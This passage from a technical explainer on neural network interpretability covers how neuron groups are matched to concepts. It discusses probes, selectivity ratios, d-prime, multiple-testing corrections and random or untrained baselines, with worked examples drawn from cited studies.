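Another option is to train a new probe for each group, using only that group's neurons:

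p(concept | h) = sigmoid(w_G · h_G + b)

The score is the probe's accuracy or F1 on held-out data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true examples it detects). If two groups each contain one of a pair of identical neurons, each group's probe can use its own copy, so neither score is lowered. In the recipe example, neuron 1 alone classifies three of the four passages correctly, and neuron 2 alone does no better than guessing.

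The method grew out of work on single neurons. Researchers ranked neurons by their importance to a concept, trained a classifier on the top few, and treated high accuracy as proof of a good ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that this confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. A powerful classifier can do well even with badly chosen neurons. A ranking taken from one type of classifier may also look best when tested with the same type.

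They therefore tested each ranking with two classifiers, at least one of which was unrelated to it, and gave the classifiers more and more of the top-ranked neurons. They also measured probe selectivity, which is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on random ones and is unrelated to a group's selectivity ratio. Their own ranking method, Probeless, uses no classifier. It takes a neuron's mean activation on words with the concept and subtracts its mean on other words.

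Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, tried to avoid the problem by searching directly for the best set of neurons. Their "sparse probes" may use at most k neurons. The search is hard because the number of possible sets grows quickly with k. A layer of 14,336 neurons has about 103 million pairs and 490 billion triples. For small k, they first kept the neurons with the largest differences in mean activation, then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among them for the probe's training objective. For larger k, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

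Gurnee and colleagues applied this to more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features ranged from parts of speech and programming languages to the occupations of famous people. Early layers represented many features, such as the compound "social security", through combinations of polysemantic neurons. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features, such as whether text is Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied a lot between features. The researchers cautioned that they could not prove that any neuron responds to just one thing.

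They also used precision and recall to diagnose imperfect matches. High recall with low precision suggests that the neurons respond to something broader than the concept, or to several things. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to something narrower, such as French nouns instead of all French text.

Sparse probes use labels to choose neurons, so they do not test groups found without labels, but they do provide a useful benchmark. If the best 20 neurons in a layer detect cooking with an F1 of 0.95 and an unsupervised group of 20 reaches only 0.70, most of the layer's information about cooking is easier to read from neurons outside the group.

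### How well rankings agree

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, later compared six ranking methods on three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of each layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. They trained unregularized linear classifiers to predict parts of speech from BERT's neurons, using either the neurons that one of four methods ranked highest or random neurons. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each method's choices matched a ranking pooled from all the methods.

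| Ranking method | Accuracy with 30 neurons | Accuracy with 100 neurons | Agreement with other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge probe weights | 95% | 98% | 0.36 |
| Lasso probe weights | 93% | 96% | 0.47 |
| Probeless | 92% | 96% | 0.53 |
| Overlap of strong activations with the concept | 91% | 95% | 0.37 |
| Random neurons | 81% | 92% | 0.02 |

A probe on a hundred random neurons reached 92% accuracy, only three to six points below probes on chosen neurons. A probe restricted to a large group will therefore do well on almost any concept the layer represents, and its accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of probes on random groups of the same size. This would be a serious problem for the modules of roughly 50,000 neurons that Yu and colleagues found.

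The ridge results illustrate the problem with ranking neurons by weight. Ridge and lasso are the same linear classifier with different penalties, yet the top neurons under ridge overlapped by at most 29% with those of any other method. Fan and colleagues suggest that ridge favours sets of correlated neurons while lasso picks a few individually predictive ones, which fits the example of identical neurons. Lasso's top neurons overlapped more with those of Probeless, which trains no classifier, than with those of ridge. The overlap between lasso and Probeless was 55% in BERT's first layer.

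Ridge ranks first on accuracy but below lasso and Probeless on agreement, so the ranking also depends on the test. Fan and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of quality, but acknowledge that similar methods could score higher than a better one because they agree with each other.

### Scoring the group's activation directly

If researchers already have labels, they can skip the probe's weights and measure how well the group's own activation separates positive from negative examples. They standardise the neurons, average them into one number per passage, and compare that number with the labels. Three scores are common for this comparison. Suppose a group's mean activations are 5, 3 and 2 on three cooking passages and 4, 1 and 0 on three others.

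- AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Seven of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Average precision works down the list from the highest activation. At each positive example, it takes the share of examples so far that are positive, then averages those shares. Here it is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81.
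- F1 requires a threshold. With a threshold of 1.5, the group detects all three cooking passages and one other, so precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86.

The scores differ most when the concept is rare. With ten copies of each negative passage, AUROC would still be 0.78, but average precision would fall to 0.47 and the best possible F1 to 0.50. Someone choosing a group to use as a monitor would probably care more about the two lower scores, because most of the group's alarms would be false.

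*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision to score single MLP neurons, ranking sentences by each neuron's value at the final token. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) use F1 and study directions in a model's activations rather than groups of neurons. For each concept, they chose the layer and threshold with the highest F1 on validation data, then reported F1 on separate test data. A researcher can easily use the same procedure to choose the best neuron group. Separate test data are needed because the highest validation score among many candidates will be partly due to luck.

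Goldberg and colleagues also found that the method of combining token activations across a passage or image affects how well a concept is detected. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, most tokens inside an example of a concept had activations that looked no different from those of tokens outside it, but a few had extreme activations. Taking the highest token activation gave an F1 of 0.83 on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, compared with 0.67 for the mean. On GoEmotions, a set of texts labelled by emotion, the figures were 0.45 and 0.28. If neuron groups behave similarly, averaging over a whole passage could hide a real match. Averaging over neurons can also hide a match when some neurons in the group respond to the concept with negative activations.

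### Averaging over neurons

Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, avoid this cancellation by scoring each neuron before averaging. Their networks are concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that must first predict a list of human concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use only those predictions to name the species. The units are filters, which are the equivalent of neurons in this type of image network. Huang and colleagues cluster the filters by correlation, without using labels, and define

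q(u, i) = |correlation of filter u's activation with the labels for concept i|

Each group gets the concept with the highest average q across its filters. Group coherence measures how well that concept matches the individual filters. For each filter, it divides q for the group's concept by the filter's highest q for any concept, then averages these ratios over the filters and over the groups.

Suppose a group has two filters. One has correlations of 0.40 with "red beak" and 0.10 with "striped wing", and the other has 0.20 and 0.25. The group's concept is "red beak", which has the higher average correlation (0.30). The group's coherence is (0.40/0.40 + 0.20/0.25)/2 = 0.90. If all four correlations were ten times smaller, the coherence would still be 0.90, so a high value does not show that the group detects its concept well. A group with one filter always has a coherence of 1.

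A second measure, concept coverage, starts from the concept. It takes the filters that correlate with a concept above a threshold, usually 0.3, and calculates the share that fall in the concept's best group. The two measures pull against each other as the number of groups changes. These are the results for a network that Huang and colleagues trained on bird photographs, with an extra term in the loss to encourage distinct groups:

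| Number of groups | Group coherence | Concept coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

With 64 groups, almost every group looks pure, but the best group for a concept contains only 15% of the filters related to that concept. This grouping would rank first of the four on coherence alone.

Huang and colleagues also compared three types of network on the bird photographs, using 16 groups. All three predicted the concepts with about 91% accuracy, but coherence ranged from 0.61 to 0.86 and coverage from 0.17 to 0.44. An accurate concept classifier therefore does not imply that any one group holds the concept. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not be reliable.

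### Scoring by removal

All these scores measure what a group responds to. To find which group the model uses, a researcher can instead match a concept to a group by the effect of removing the group. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) does something like this in GPT-2 Large. It switches off one neuron at a time and adds up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of words that represent a concept, such as hateful terms. It then chooses the cluster whose neurons have the largest average effect. The clusters depend on the neurons' responses to a vector built from examples of the concept, so finding them requires labels, but the score would work for any group.

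Averaging the effects of single neurons is risky when the neurons can replace one another, as the six "an" neurons can. It is safer to remove each whole group and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size.

### Best match or one-to-one

Once every pair has a score, the researcher still has to choose the matches. Suppose these are the AUROCs for two groups and two concepts:

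| | Cooking | Law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Group 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Matching each group to its highest-scoring concept labels both groups as cooking and leaves law without a group. Matching each concept to its highest-scoring group puts both concepts in group 1 and leaves group 2 without a label. One-to-one assignment uses each group and concept only once and maximises the total score. It matches law to group 1 and cooking to group 2, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.45 for the reverse pairing. Twenty groups and twenty concepts can be paired in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing quickly.

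One-to-one assignment prevents a single broad group from being matched to every concept. But it assumes that each concept has its own group, which nobody has established for neural networks. In the example, it labels group 1 with its second-best concept. It can also give a leftover group a nearly random match.

Best match allows several groups to share a concept, which seems more realistic, but it also assigns a concept to every group unless the researcher sets a minimum score. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) used best match on single neurons in ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences. They gave each of 3,394 neurons the concept with the highest AUROC from a set that included the 20 amino acids, groups of chemically similar amino acids, and repeated stretches of protein. Almost all the neurons scored far above a random baseline, and individual amino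 acids were the most common match. For some later comparisons, they kept only matches with an AUROC of at least 0.75.

Best match with a minimum score is probably the better default for neuron groups. Publishing the whole table would also help, since group 1 scores 0.90 for cooking and 0.85 for law, and that small difference is a weak reason to call it a cooking group rather than a law group.

### Has anyone run the whole procedure?

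No published study appears to have trained classifiers for a whole taxonomy of concepts and mapped them onto neuron groups found without labels, though two of the studies above come close.

Yu and colleagues' classifier predicts the category of an instruction from the average activity of modules found without labels. This reverses the usual method, in which a classifier is matched to a group of neurons. Its high accuracy doesn't require any module to correspond to a category, because the classifier could recognise translation from high activity in two modules and low activity in a third. Yu and colleagues also found that each module was most active on its own set of inputs, but their algorithm selected the neurons and inputs to produce this result.

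Huang and colleagues matched groups to human concepts in both directions, using labelled photographs of birds, faces and animals. But they had trained their networks to predict those same concepts, so matching groups are less surprising than they would be in a language model trained only to predict text. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an ordinary network categorizes things as people do.

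## How is a selectivity ratio calculated?

A selectivity ratio is a group's response to its concept divided by its response to everything else. In the cooking example, the group's mean activation was 3.0 on cooking and 0.5 elsewhere, so the ratio was 6. Researchers measure "response" in several ways, which can give very different ratios for the same group.

### Activation, firing and damage

The simplest ratio compares mean activations:

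activation ratio = mean activation on the concept ÷ mean activation elsewhere

Another counts how often the group fires, which means how often its activation exceeds a threshold t:

firing ratio = share of concept inputs above t ÷ share of other inputs above t

A group that exceeds the threshold on 30% of cooking passages and 2% of other passages has a firing ratio of 15.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used a variant of this ratio on neurons that recur in independently trained models. They took each neuron's 20 strongest activations and divided the share that fell in a category, such as computer code, by the category's share of all tokens. A value of 1 means the neurons favour the category no more than its frequency would predict. This ratio has a maximum because the denominator covers all the text, including the category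 itself. Code made up 12% of the tokens, so its ratio could not exceed 8.4 even if every top activation fell in code. For formal and scientific text, which made up 46%, the maximum was only 2.2.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, turns the same idea into a yes-or-no rule. A neuron counts as selective for Tamil script if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fall in Tamil-script passages. Half of the 6,000 test passages were in Tamil script, so if all passages are equally long, a neuron with exactly 16 is four times as likely to have a top activation on a Tamil-script token as on any other token. If only a tenth of the passages were in Tamil script, the same rule would require a ratio of 36 instead of 4.

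The third kind of ratio measures what happens when researchers remove the group:

damage ratio = rise in loss on the concept ÷ mean rise in loss on other concepts

The first two ratios describe what the group responds to, while the damage ratio describes what the model needs it for.

### A damage ratio for language neurons

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons specific to each of seven languages. The researchers used language labels to choose the neurons, so these are not unsupervised groups, but the ratio would work for any groups. To disable a language's neurons, they replaced each neuron's activation with its mean on the other languages. They then measured the rise in loss on all seven languages. Repeating this for each language gives a table with seven rows and seven columns, in which the diagonal holds the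 damage to each set's own language. For neurons assigned to a single language, the formula is

selectivity = Σₖ D(k, k) ÷ Σₖ [mean of D(k, j) over all j ≠ k]

where D(k, j) is the rise in loss on language j after disabling the neurons for language k. The paper also describes this as the diagonal sum divided by the off-diagonal sum, which would be a different number. The formula averages the six off-diagonal entries in each row before adding up the rows, and this makes the ratio six times larger. The published values fit the formula.

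On Wikipedia text, the new method's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had a selectivity ratio of 274, compared with 23 for an older method. Shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations damaged the target language and the others equally, giving a ratio of 1.

Because the formula adds up the damage before dividing, one number can hide large differences between languages. Disabling the Spanish neurons raised the loss on Spanish by 1.843, but disabling the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.009. Chinese contributed about 0.1% of the numerator, so the ratio would have been almost as high if its neurons had done nothing. (The researchers found that Chinese shares most of its neurons with Japanese, and disabling the shared set did hurt both languages.)

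Damage also depends on how researchers disable the neurons. Replacing the English neurons' activations with their mean on other languages raised the loss on English by 1.466. Setting them to zero raised it by only 0.011, because they already averaged close to zero on English.

Gated neurons add another choice, since either the gate's output or the full product of gate and input can serve as the activation. The ratio of 274 uses the gate's output. It fell to 97 when the researchers used the full product to select and replace neurons.

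### Zero points and small denominators

Suppose two groups have these mean activations:

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean on the concept | 0.60 | 0.012 |
| Mean elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Ratio | 6 | 12 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| Ratio after adding 0.1 to every activation | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Difference after adding 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.011 |

Group B has twice the ratio of group A, but its activation changes far less. Adding 0.1 to every activation reverses the ranking, although both groups still distinguish the concept just as well. A network could make the same predictions with the extra 0.1 if a later step subtracted its effect.

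A selectivity ratio makes sense only if an activation of zero has a clear meaning. With ReLU it does, because a neuron at zero adds nothing to the model's output. A gated neuron also adds nothing when its full product is zero, but that product can be negative or positive, so zero is not its minimum as it is with ReLU.

Group B's ratio is also unstable because its denominator is so small. If the mean elsewhere were 0.002 instead of 0.001, B's ratio would fall from 12 to 6. The same increase would lower A's ratio only from 6 to 5.9.

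The same problem appears in real data on the language neurons. Disabling the neurons that both the old and new methods chose raised the loss by 0.265 on their own language and about 0.001 on the others, for a ratio of 203. Disabling the neurons that only the new method chose raised the loss by 0.295 on their own language and about 0.004 on the others, for a ratio of 75. The first set looks nearly three times as selective because of a difference of less than 0.003 in the loss increase on other languages. On a second collection of texts, the first set's ratio was 461.

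Damage can also be negative, meaning that accuracy rises when neurons are disabled. On a reading comprehension test, disabling the new method's neurons cut accuracy by 4.94 percentage points in the target language, while average accuracy in the other languages rose by 0.02 points. Dividing the damage in the target language by the average damage in the others gives −247, which looks absurd for a nearly ideal result. The researchers sensibly reported the two numbers separately.

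### Activations of mixed sign

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also gives the mean gate outputs of its neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The activation ratios below come from dividing those rounded means, so the large ratios are approximate.

| Neurons for | Mean on own language | Mean on other languages | Activation ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
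| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.05 | 19 | 1.85 |
| French | 1.13 | −0.03 | −38 | 2.12 |
| Spanish | 1.17 | −0.01 | −117 | 2.05 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 1.61 |

All four sets separate their own language from the others by roughly two standard deviations, yet their ratios range from −117 to 19. The French and Spanish ratios differ mainly because one denominator is 0.02 closer to zero. The English neurons mostly become less active on English, so their ratio is below 1.

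Standardising the neurons first, as researchers often do before training a probe, makes the ratio even less informative. A standardised neuron has a mean of zero over the whole dataset, so its mean on inputs with the concept and its mean on the other inputs must sum to zero when each is weighted by its number of inputs. If 10% of the inputs contain the concept, every neuron whose two means differ has a ratio of exactly −9, whatever it responds to.

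### Alternatives to a ratio

The difference of means is the mean on the concept minus the mean elsewhere. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) uses it to measure how selective a brain area is for language, by subtracting the response to strings of non-words from the response to sentences. Adding a constant to every value leaves the difference unchanged, and it also works with negative values. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen disabled neurons selected for English and subtracted the damage to Chinese from the damage to English. In Llama-3.1-70B the result was −4.2, so disabling the neurons damaged Chinese more, although the researchers could not rule out chance.

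A raw difference depends on the scale of the activations, which makes it hard to compare between models. Multiplying group B's activations by 50 raises its difference from 0.011 to 0.55, above group A's, even though dividing B's output weights by 50 would cancel the change. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they added concept vectors to the residual stream of five Qwen3 models. The same raw setting changed the stream by 12% to 27% of its size, depending on the model.

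Dividing the difference by the spread of the activations removes the units. The result is d-prime:

d′ = (mean on the concept − mean elsewhere) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation in d′ usually combines the standard deviations of the two sets of inputs, s₁ and s₂, as √((s₁² + s₂²)/2). If group A's standard deviation is 0.25 in both sets, its d′ is 2. Group B's d′ is 5.5 if its standard deviation is 0.002, but only 0.55 if it is 0.02. Group B could therefore be a much better or much worse detector than A, and we can't tell which from its ratio or difference.

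Held-out data matter for d′ too. Wu and colleagues found that the most selective single neurons in one model had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to choose them and about 2 on held-out data, where several concepts scored worse than made-up ones.

The class selectivity index is another way to keep the numbers manageable:

index = (a − b) ÷ (a + b)

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) adapted this index from neuroscience for image classifiers. In that paper, a is a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and b is its mean activation on all other classes. The index equals (R − 1)/(R + 1), where R = a/b, so it contains the same information as the ratio on a scale from 0 to 1. Groups A and B score 0.71 and 0.85, while ratios of 75 and 203 become 0.97 and 0.99. Small denominators distort the index less than the ratio, but the index still depends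 on the zero point. Adding 0.1 to every activation lowers A's score to 0.56 and B's to 0.05.

Because a is the highest mean by definition, the index is above zero even for a unit whose responses are pure noise. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds a tiny constant to the denominator so that a unit that never fires scores 0. The paper also points out that a unit with some information about many classes gets a low score.

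Negative activations can also push this index outside its range of 0 to 1. *Towards Interpretable Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2021), which studies networks that estimate distance from a single photograph, avoids this by taking absolute values first. But a unit that averages +2 at one distance and −2 at all others would then score 0, despite responding very differently to that one distance.

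Average precision, described in the previous section, uses only the order of the activations, not how far apart they are. Adding a constant to all the activations or multiplying them by a positive number leaves it unchanged, so *Psychological Concept Neurons* could apply it to values from before the nonlinearity, which are often negative. But it gives a low score to a neuron that signals its concept with strongly negative values, unless the researcher also tries the reverse order.

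For most neuron groups, d′ and average precision are probably better than a ratio. But a ratio is easier to explain and works reasonably well when activations cannot be negative and the denominator is not close to zero.

### Group size and the order of averaging

Larger groups tend to have lower ratios if the extra neurons are less specific. Suppose we add 20 neurons that average 0.5 on everything to the 20 cooking neurons, which have means of 3.0 and 0.5. The group's means become 1.75 and 0.5, and the ratio drops from 6 to 3.5. The ratio for language neurons also fell steadily as the researchers relaxed their threshold and admitted more neurons.

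Some researchers divide damage by the number of neurons to compare groups of different sizes. Damage per neuron to their own languages was 4.9 times as high for the new language neurons as for those found by the older method. But this measure relies on damage adding up across neurons, which it often doesn't. For example, the six "an" neurons can substitute for one another.

The ratio also depends on whether researchers average over neurons before or after dividing. If groups A and B were single neurons in one group, averaging their activations first would give 0.306 ÷ 0.0505, a ratio of 6.1. Calculating each neuron's ratio and then averaging would give (6 + 12)/2 = 9. Neurons with the largest activations dominate the first result, while those with the smallest denominators dominate the second. Averaging first is usually safer, because one nearly silent neuron cannot produce a huge ratio for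 the whole group.

### What counts as "elsewhere"

Suppose a cooking group averages 3.0 on recipes, 0.2 on football, 0.3 on law and 2.0 on instruction manuals.

| Comparison | Mean elsewhere | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Football and law | 0.25 | 12 |
| Football, law and manuals, weighted equally | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| All three, with manuals as 10% of the passages | 0.43 | 7.1 |
| Manuals only | 2.0 | 1.5 |

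The group's behaviour is the same in every row. Its ratio depends on whether the comparison includes anything that resembles cooking, and on how many such passages there are. (A later section covers related concepts in the denominator.)

Selectivity can also depend on the length of the concept list. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) scores how surprising a neuron's association with a concept would be by chance, then normalises over all the concepts on its list. According to the paper, shorter lists tend to give higher selectivity, and the score ignores concepts that are not on the list.

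### Probe selectivity is something else

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use "selectivity" for a property of a probe. They wanted to know whether a probe's high accuracy reflects what the network represents or the probe has simply learned the task.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared. If "cat" got tag 17, every "cat" had tag 17. A probe can solve this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The definition is then

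probe selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an older language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second can memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe on the second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

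This formula doesn't include neuron groups, so a probe can have high selectivity even when no group matches its concept. A group can also have a ratio of 100 without a trained probe. The term is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it the same way.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks, arguing that random tags can produce a fairly trivial task that looks nothing like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy was substantially lower with a random model than with the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe, which makes the subtraction harder to interpret.

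The method also does not transfer easily to concepts such as cooking, which apply to whole passages. It relies on words recurring in the test data, where a probe can use the random tags it memorised. Because passages rarely recur, a probe trained on random passage labels would get about 50% on held-out passages however much it had memorised.

(The word has at least one more meaning. Dravid and colleagues measure selectivity without naming any concept, using excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are close to average. It can show that a neuron responds strongly to a few things but not what they are.)

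### What to publish with a ratio

Researchers should publish the two means and the standard deviations along with the ratio. Readers can then calculate the difference, the index and d′ for themselves, which they cannot do from the ratio alone. To compare the ratio with someone else's, they also need to know:

- which activation the researchers measured, how they treated negative values, and whether they standardised the neurons
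- how they combined tokens and neurons, and whether they averaged before dividing
- which inputs made up "elsewhere", and in what proportions
- how many neurons were in the group, and whether the ratio comes from held-out data
- the threshold, for a firing ratio, or the replacement value and the loss, for a damage ratio
- how much the ratio varies when they resample the inputs, especially if the denominator is close to zero

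## What does a high selectivity ratio show?

Suppose a group of neurons responds six times as strongly to text about cooking as to other text. The group may correspond to the concept of cooking, but the ratio could also come from luck, from how researchers picked the group, or from patterns in the text that even an untrained network would preserve. Even if the group does respond to cooking, it could be a poor detector of cooking, or the model might not use the group.

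### Luck across many tests

Suppose a clustering algorithm returns 500 groups that have nothing to do with cooking, and each has a 1% chance of passing a test for cooking anyway. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one group passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and on average five pass. With 50 concepts instead of one, there are 25,000 tests and about 250 false matches, enough to fill a figure with convincing examples.

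Neuroscientists demonstrated the problem in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of spots tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Some directions in the model's activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at the usual 5% significance threshold. According to the paper, these weak correlations should disappear under a standard correction.

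The simplest standard correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5% across 500 tests, each group has to pass at 0.05/500 = 0.0001. This strict threshold will reject some real matches.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false matches among those reported. Researchers sort the p-values from lowest to highest and find the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/500. They then accept the first k groups. If exactly 20 groups have p-values of 0.002 or less and the rest are far higher, the method accepts all 20, because 0.05 × 20/500 = 0.002. About one of those 20 might be false. Bonferroni would accept only the groups below 0.0001. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually better for a first search through many groups, because researchers can retest the groups it accepts.

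### Null comparisons

The p-values can come from a null comparison, in which researchers repeat the measurement where no real correspondence can exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as high as the real one) ÷ (B + 1)

Here B is the number of repetitions. If 2 of 99 null results equal or exceed the real one, p is 3/100. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0001 takes at least 9,999 repetitions.

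Researchers can correct for 500 tests with less computation by scoring all 500 groups in each repetition and keeping only the highest score. A real group passes at the 5% level if its score beats at least 95 of 99 such maxima. This works better with d′ than with a ratio, because one group with a tiny denominator can produce an enormous maximum.

The easiest null comparison is to shuffle the labels. Researchers keep the activations the same, assign the label "cooking" to passages at random, and recalculate the selectivity ratio. They should shuffle labels across whole passages rather than single tokens. Tokens from the same recipe resemble one another, so treating a thousand of them as independent evidence makes the result look far more certain than it is.

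However, shuffled labels are a weak baseline. Recipes are full of quantities, so a group that responds to numerals would easily score above it. The comparison rules out pure luck, but a group with almost any real association with cooking text will pass.

Random groups of neurons are a harder test. If random groups often reach a ratio of 5, a ratio of 6 is poor evidence that the clustering algorithm found anything. The random groups need the same number of neurons from the same layers, because both affect the ratio. They also need similar firing rates. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 passages are about cooking, and two groups fire without regard to the subject:

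| | Group that fires on 4 passages | Group that fires on 4,000 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cooking passages among them | 0.4 | 400 |
| Typical luck | 2 or more are about cooking 5% of the time | between 371 and 429 are about cooking 95% of the time |
| Resulting firing ratio | 9 or more | about 0.9 to 1.1 |

Comparing a rarely active group with random groups that fire often would therefore make its ratio look much more impressive than it is.

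In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on image classifiers. They grouped neurons by connection weights or by correlated activations, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, without matching firing rates. Even a group that beats all 19 has a p-value of 0.05, so they combined the ranks of all the groups in a network into one test, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across networks and methods.

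As in Filan's experiments, removing a real group did unusual damage more often than chance would predict. But real groups were not always more important on average than random ones, and in ResNet18, a standard network for classifying photographs, they were slightly less important. Hod and colleagues also measured whether removing a group hurt some classes much more than others. In all 20 combinations of network and grouping method, this unevenness was smaller on average for real groups than for random ones. Someone who looked only at the real groups would have found some that mattered more for certain classes, and might have named them after those classes.

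A random baseline can be high in language models too. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to the size of a number, and checked whether each responded similarly to digits ("17") and words ("seventeen"). In most of the Llama, Phi and Mistral models they tested, the correlation between the two response curves averaged 0.59 to 0.70 for these neurons, but random neurons in the same models also averaged 0.30 to 0.51.

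### Picking the winners

Researchers usually report the groups with the highest scores, which are high partly because of luck. An MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons. If none of them had anything to do with cooking, and researchers measured each neuron's d′ on 50 cooking passages and 50 others, most values would fall between −0.4 and 0.4, but the highest would be about 0.8. The highest-scoring neuron's expected d′ on new passages would be zero.

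The fall in d′ described earlier, from about 6 to about 2 on held-out data, is a large drop of this kind. It comes from one model in Wu and colleagues' August 2026 audit of 17 language models with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. A d′ of 2 is still a useful signal, except for the concepts that scored below made-up ones. Testing on held-out data removes the inflation, and a null comparison shows whether the remaining score is higher than a meaningless concept would get.

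The audit also found that the conclusion can depend on how neurons are chosen. Wu and colleagues chose neurons selective for Chinese or English, set them to zero, and measured the rise in loss on both languages. They first ranked neurons by activation times gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the loss. Removing the Chinese neurons raised loss significantly more on Chinese than on English in all 17 models, while removing the English neurons raised it significantly more on English in only five.

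This might suggest that language models have specialised neurons for Chinese but mostly not for English. Wu and colleagues then ranked neurons by how much more strongly they fired for one language than the other, and repeated the test on nine models. The Chinese and English neurons each passed in seven of the nine. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal of the asymmetry, though by these counts the asymmetry disappears. Their test set had only 12 sentences per language, so some of the variation between models could be noise. The safest conclusion is their weakest one, that most of these models have some neurons that matter more for one language than for the other.

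The selection rule can determine what kind of neuron researchers find. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the size of a number, every top neuron's activation rose or fell steadily as the number grew, because this ranking gives low scores to neurons whose activation rises and then falls. A rule that also allowed for curved responses selected neurons whose activation peaks at an intermediate number, such as 18. Their share of the top 30 neurons ranged from zero in several models to 43% in one.

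### Untrained networks

A group can pass all these tests even if the network has learned nothing about the concept. In an untrained network, the weights are random, but the same word still produces the same starting vector every time. Recipes contain words like "oven" and "simmer" more often than other text, so a group that happens to respond to those words will respond to text about cooking.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A large language model then described what activated each autoencoder feature. They scored each description by how well the large language model could use it to pick out the tokens on which the feature was active.

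The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was wider in small models. Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so two occurrences of "oven" had different vectors. The scores fell almost to chance, which suggests that consistent word vectors are enough to produce many features that seem interpretable.

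In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. A neuron group's response to recipes containing none of the usual cooking words would therefore be better evidence of learning than a high ratio on ordinary recipes.

Researchers can also keep the trained language model and make the method of analysis partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while restricting some of their weights to random values. These did almost as well as fully trained autoencoders on three common tests:

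| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
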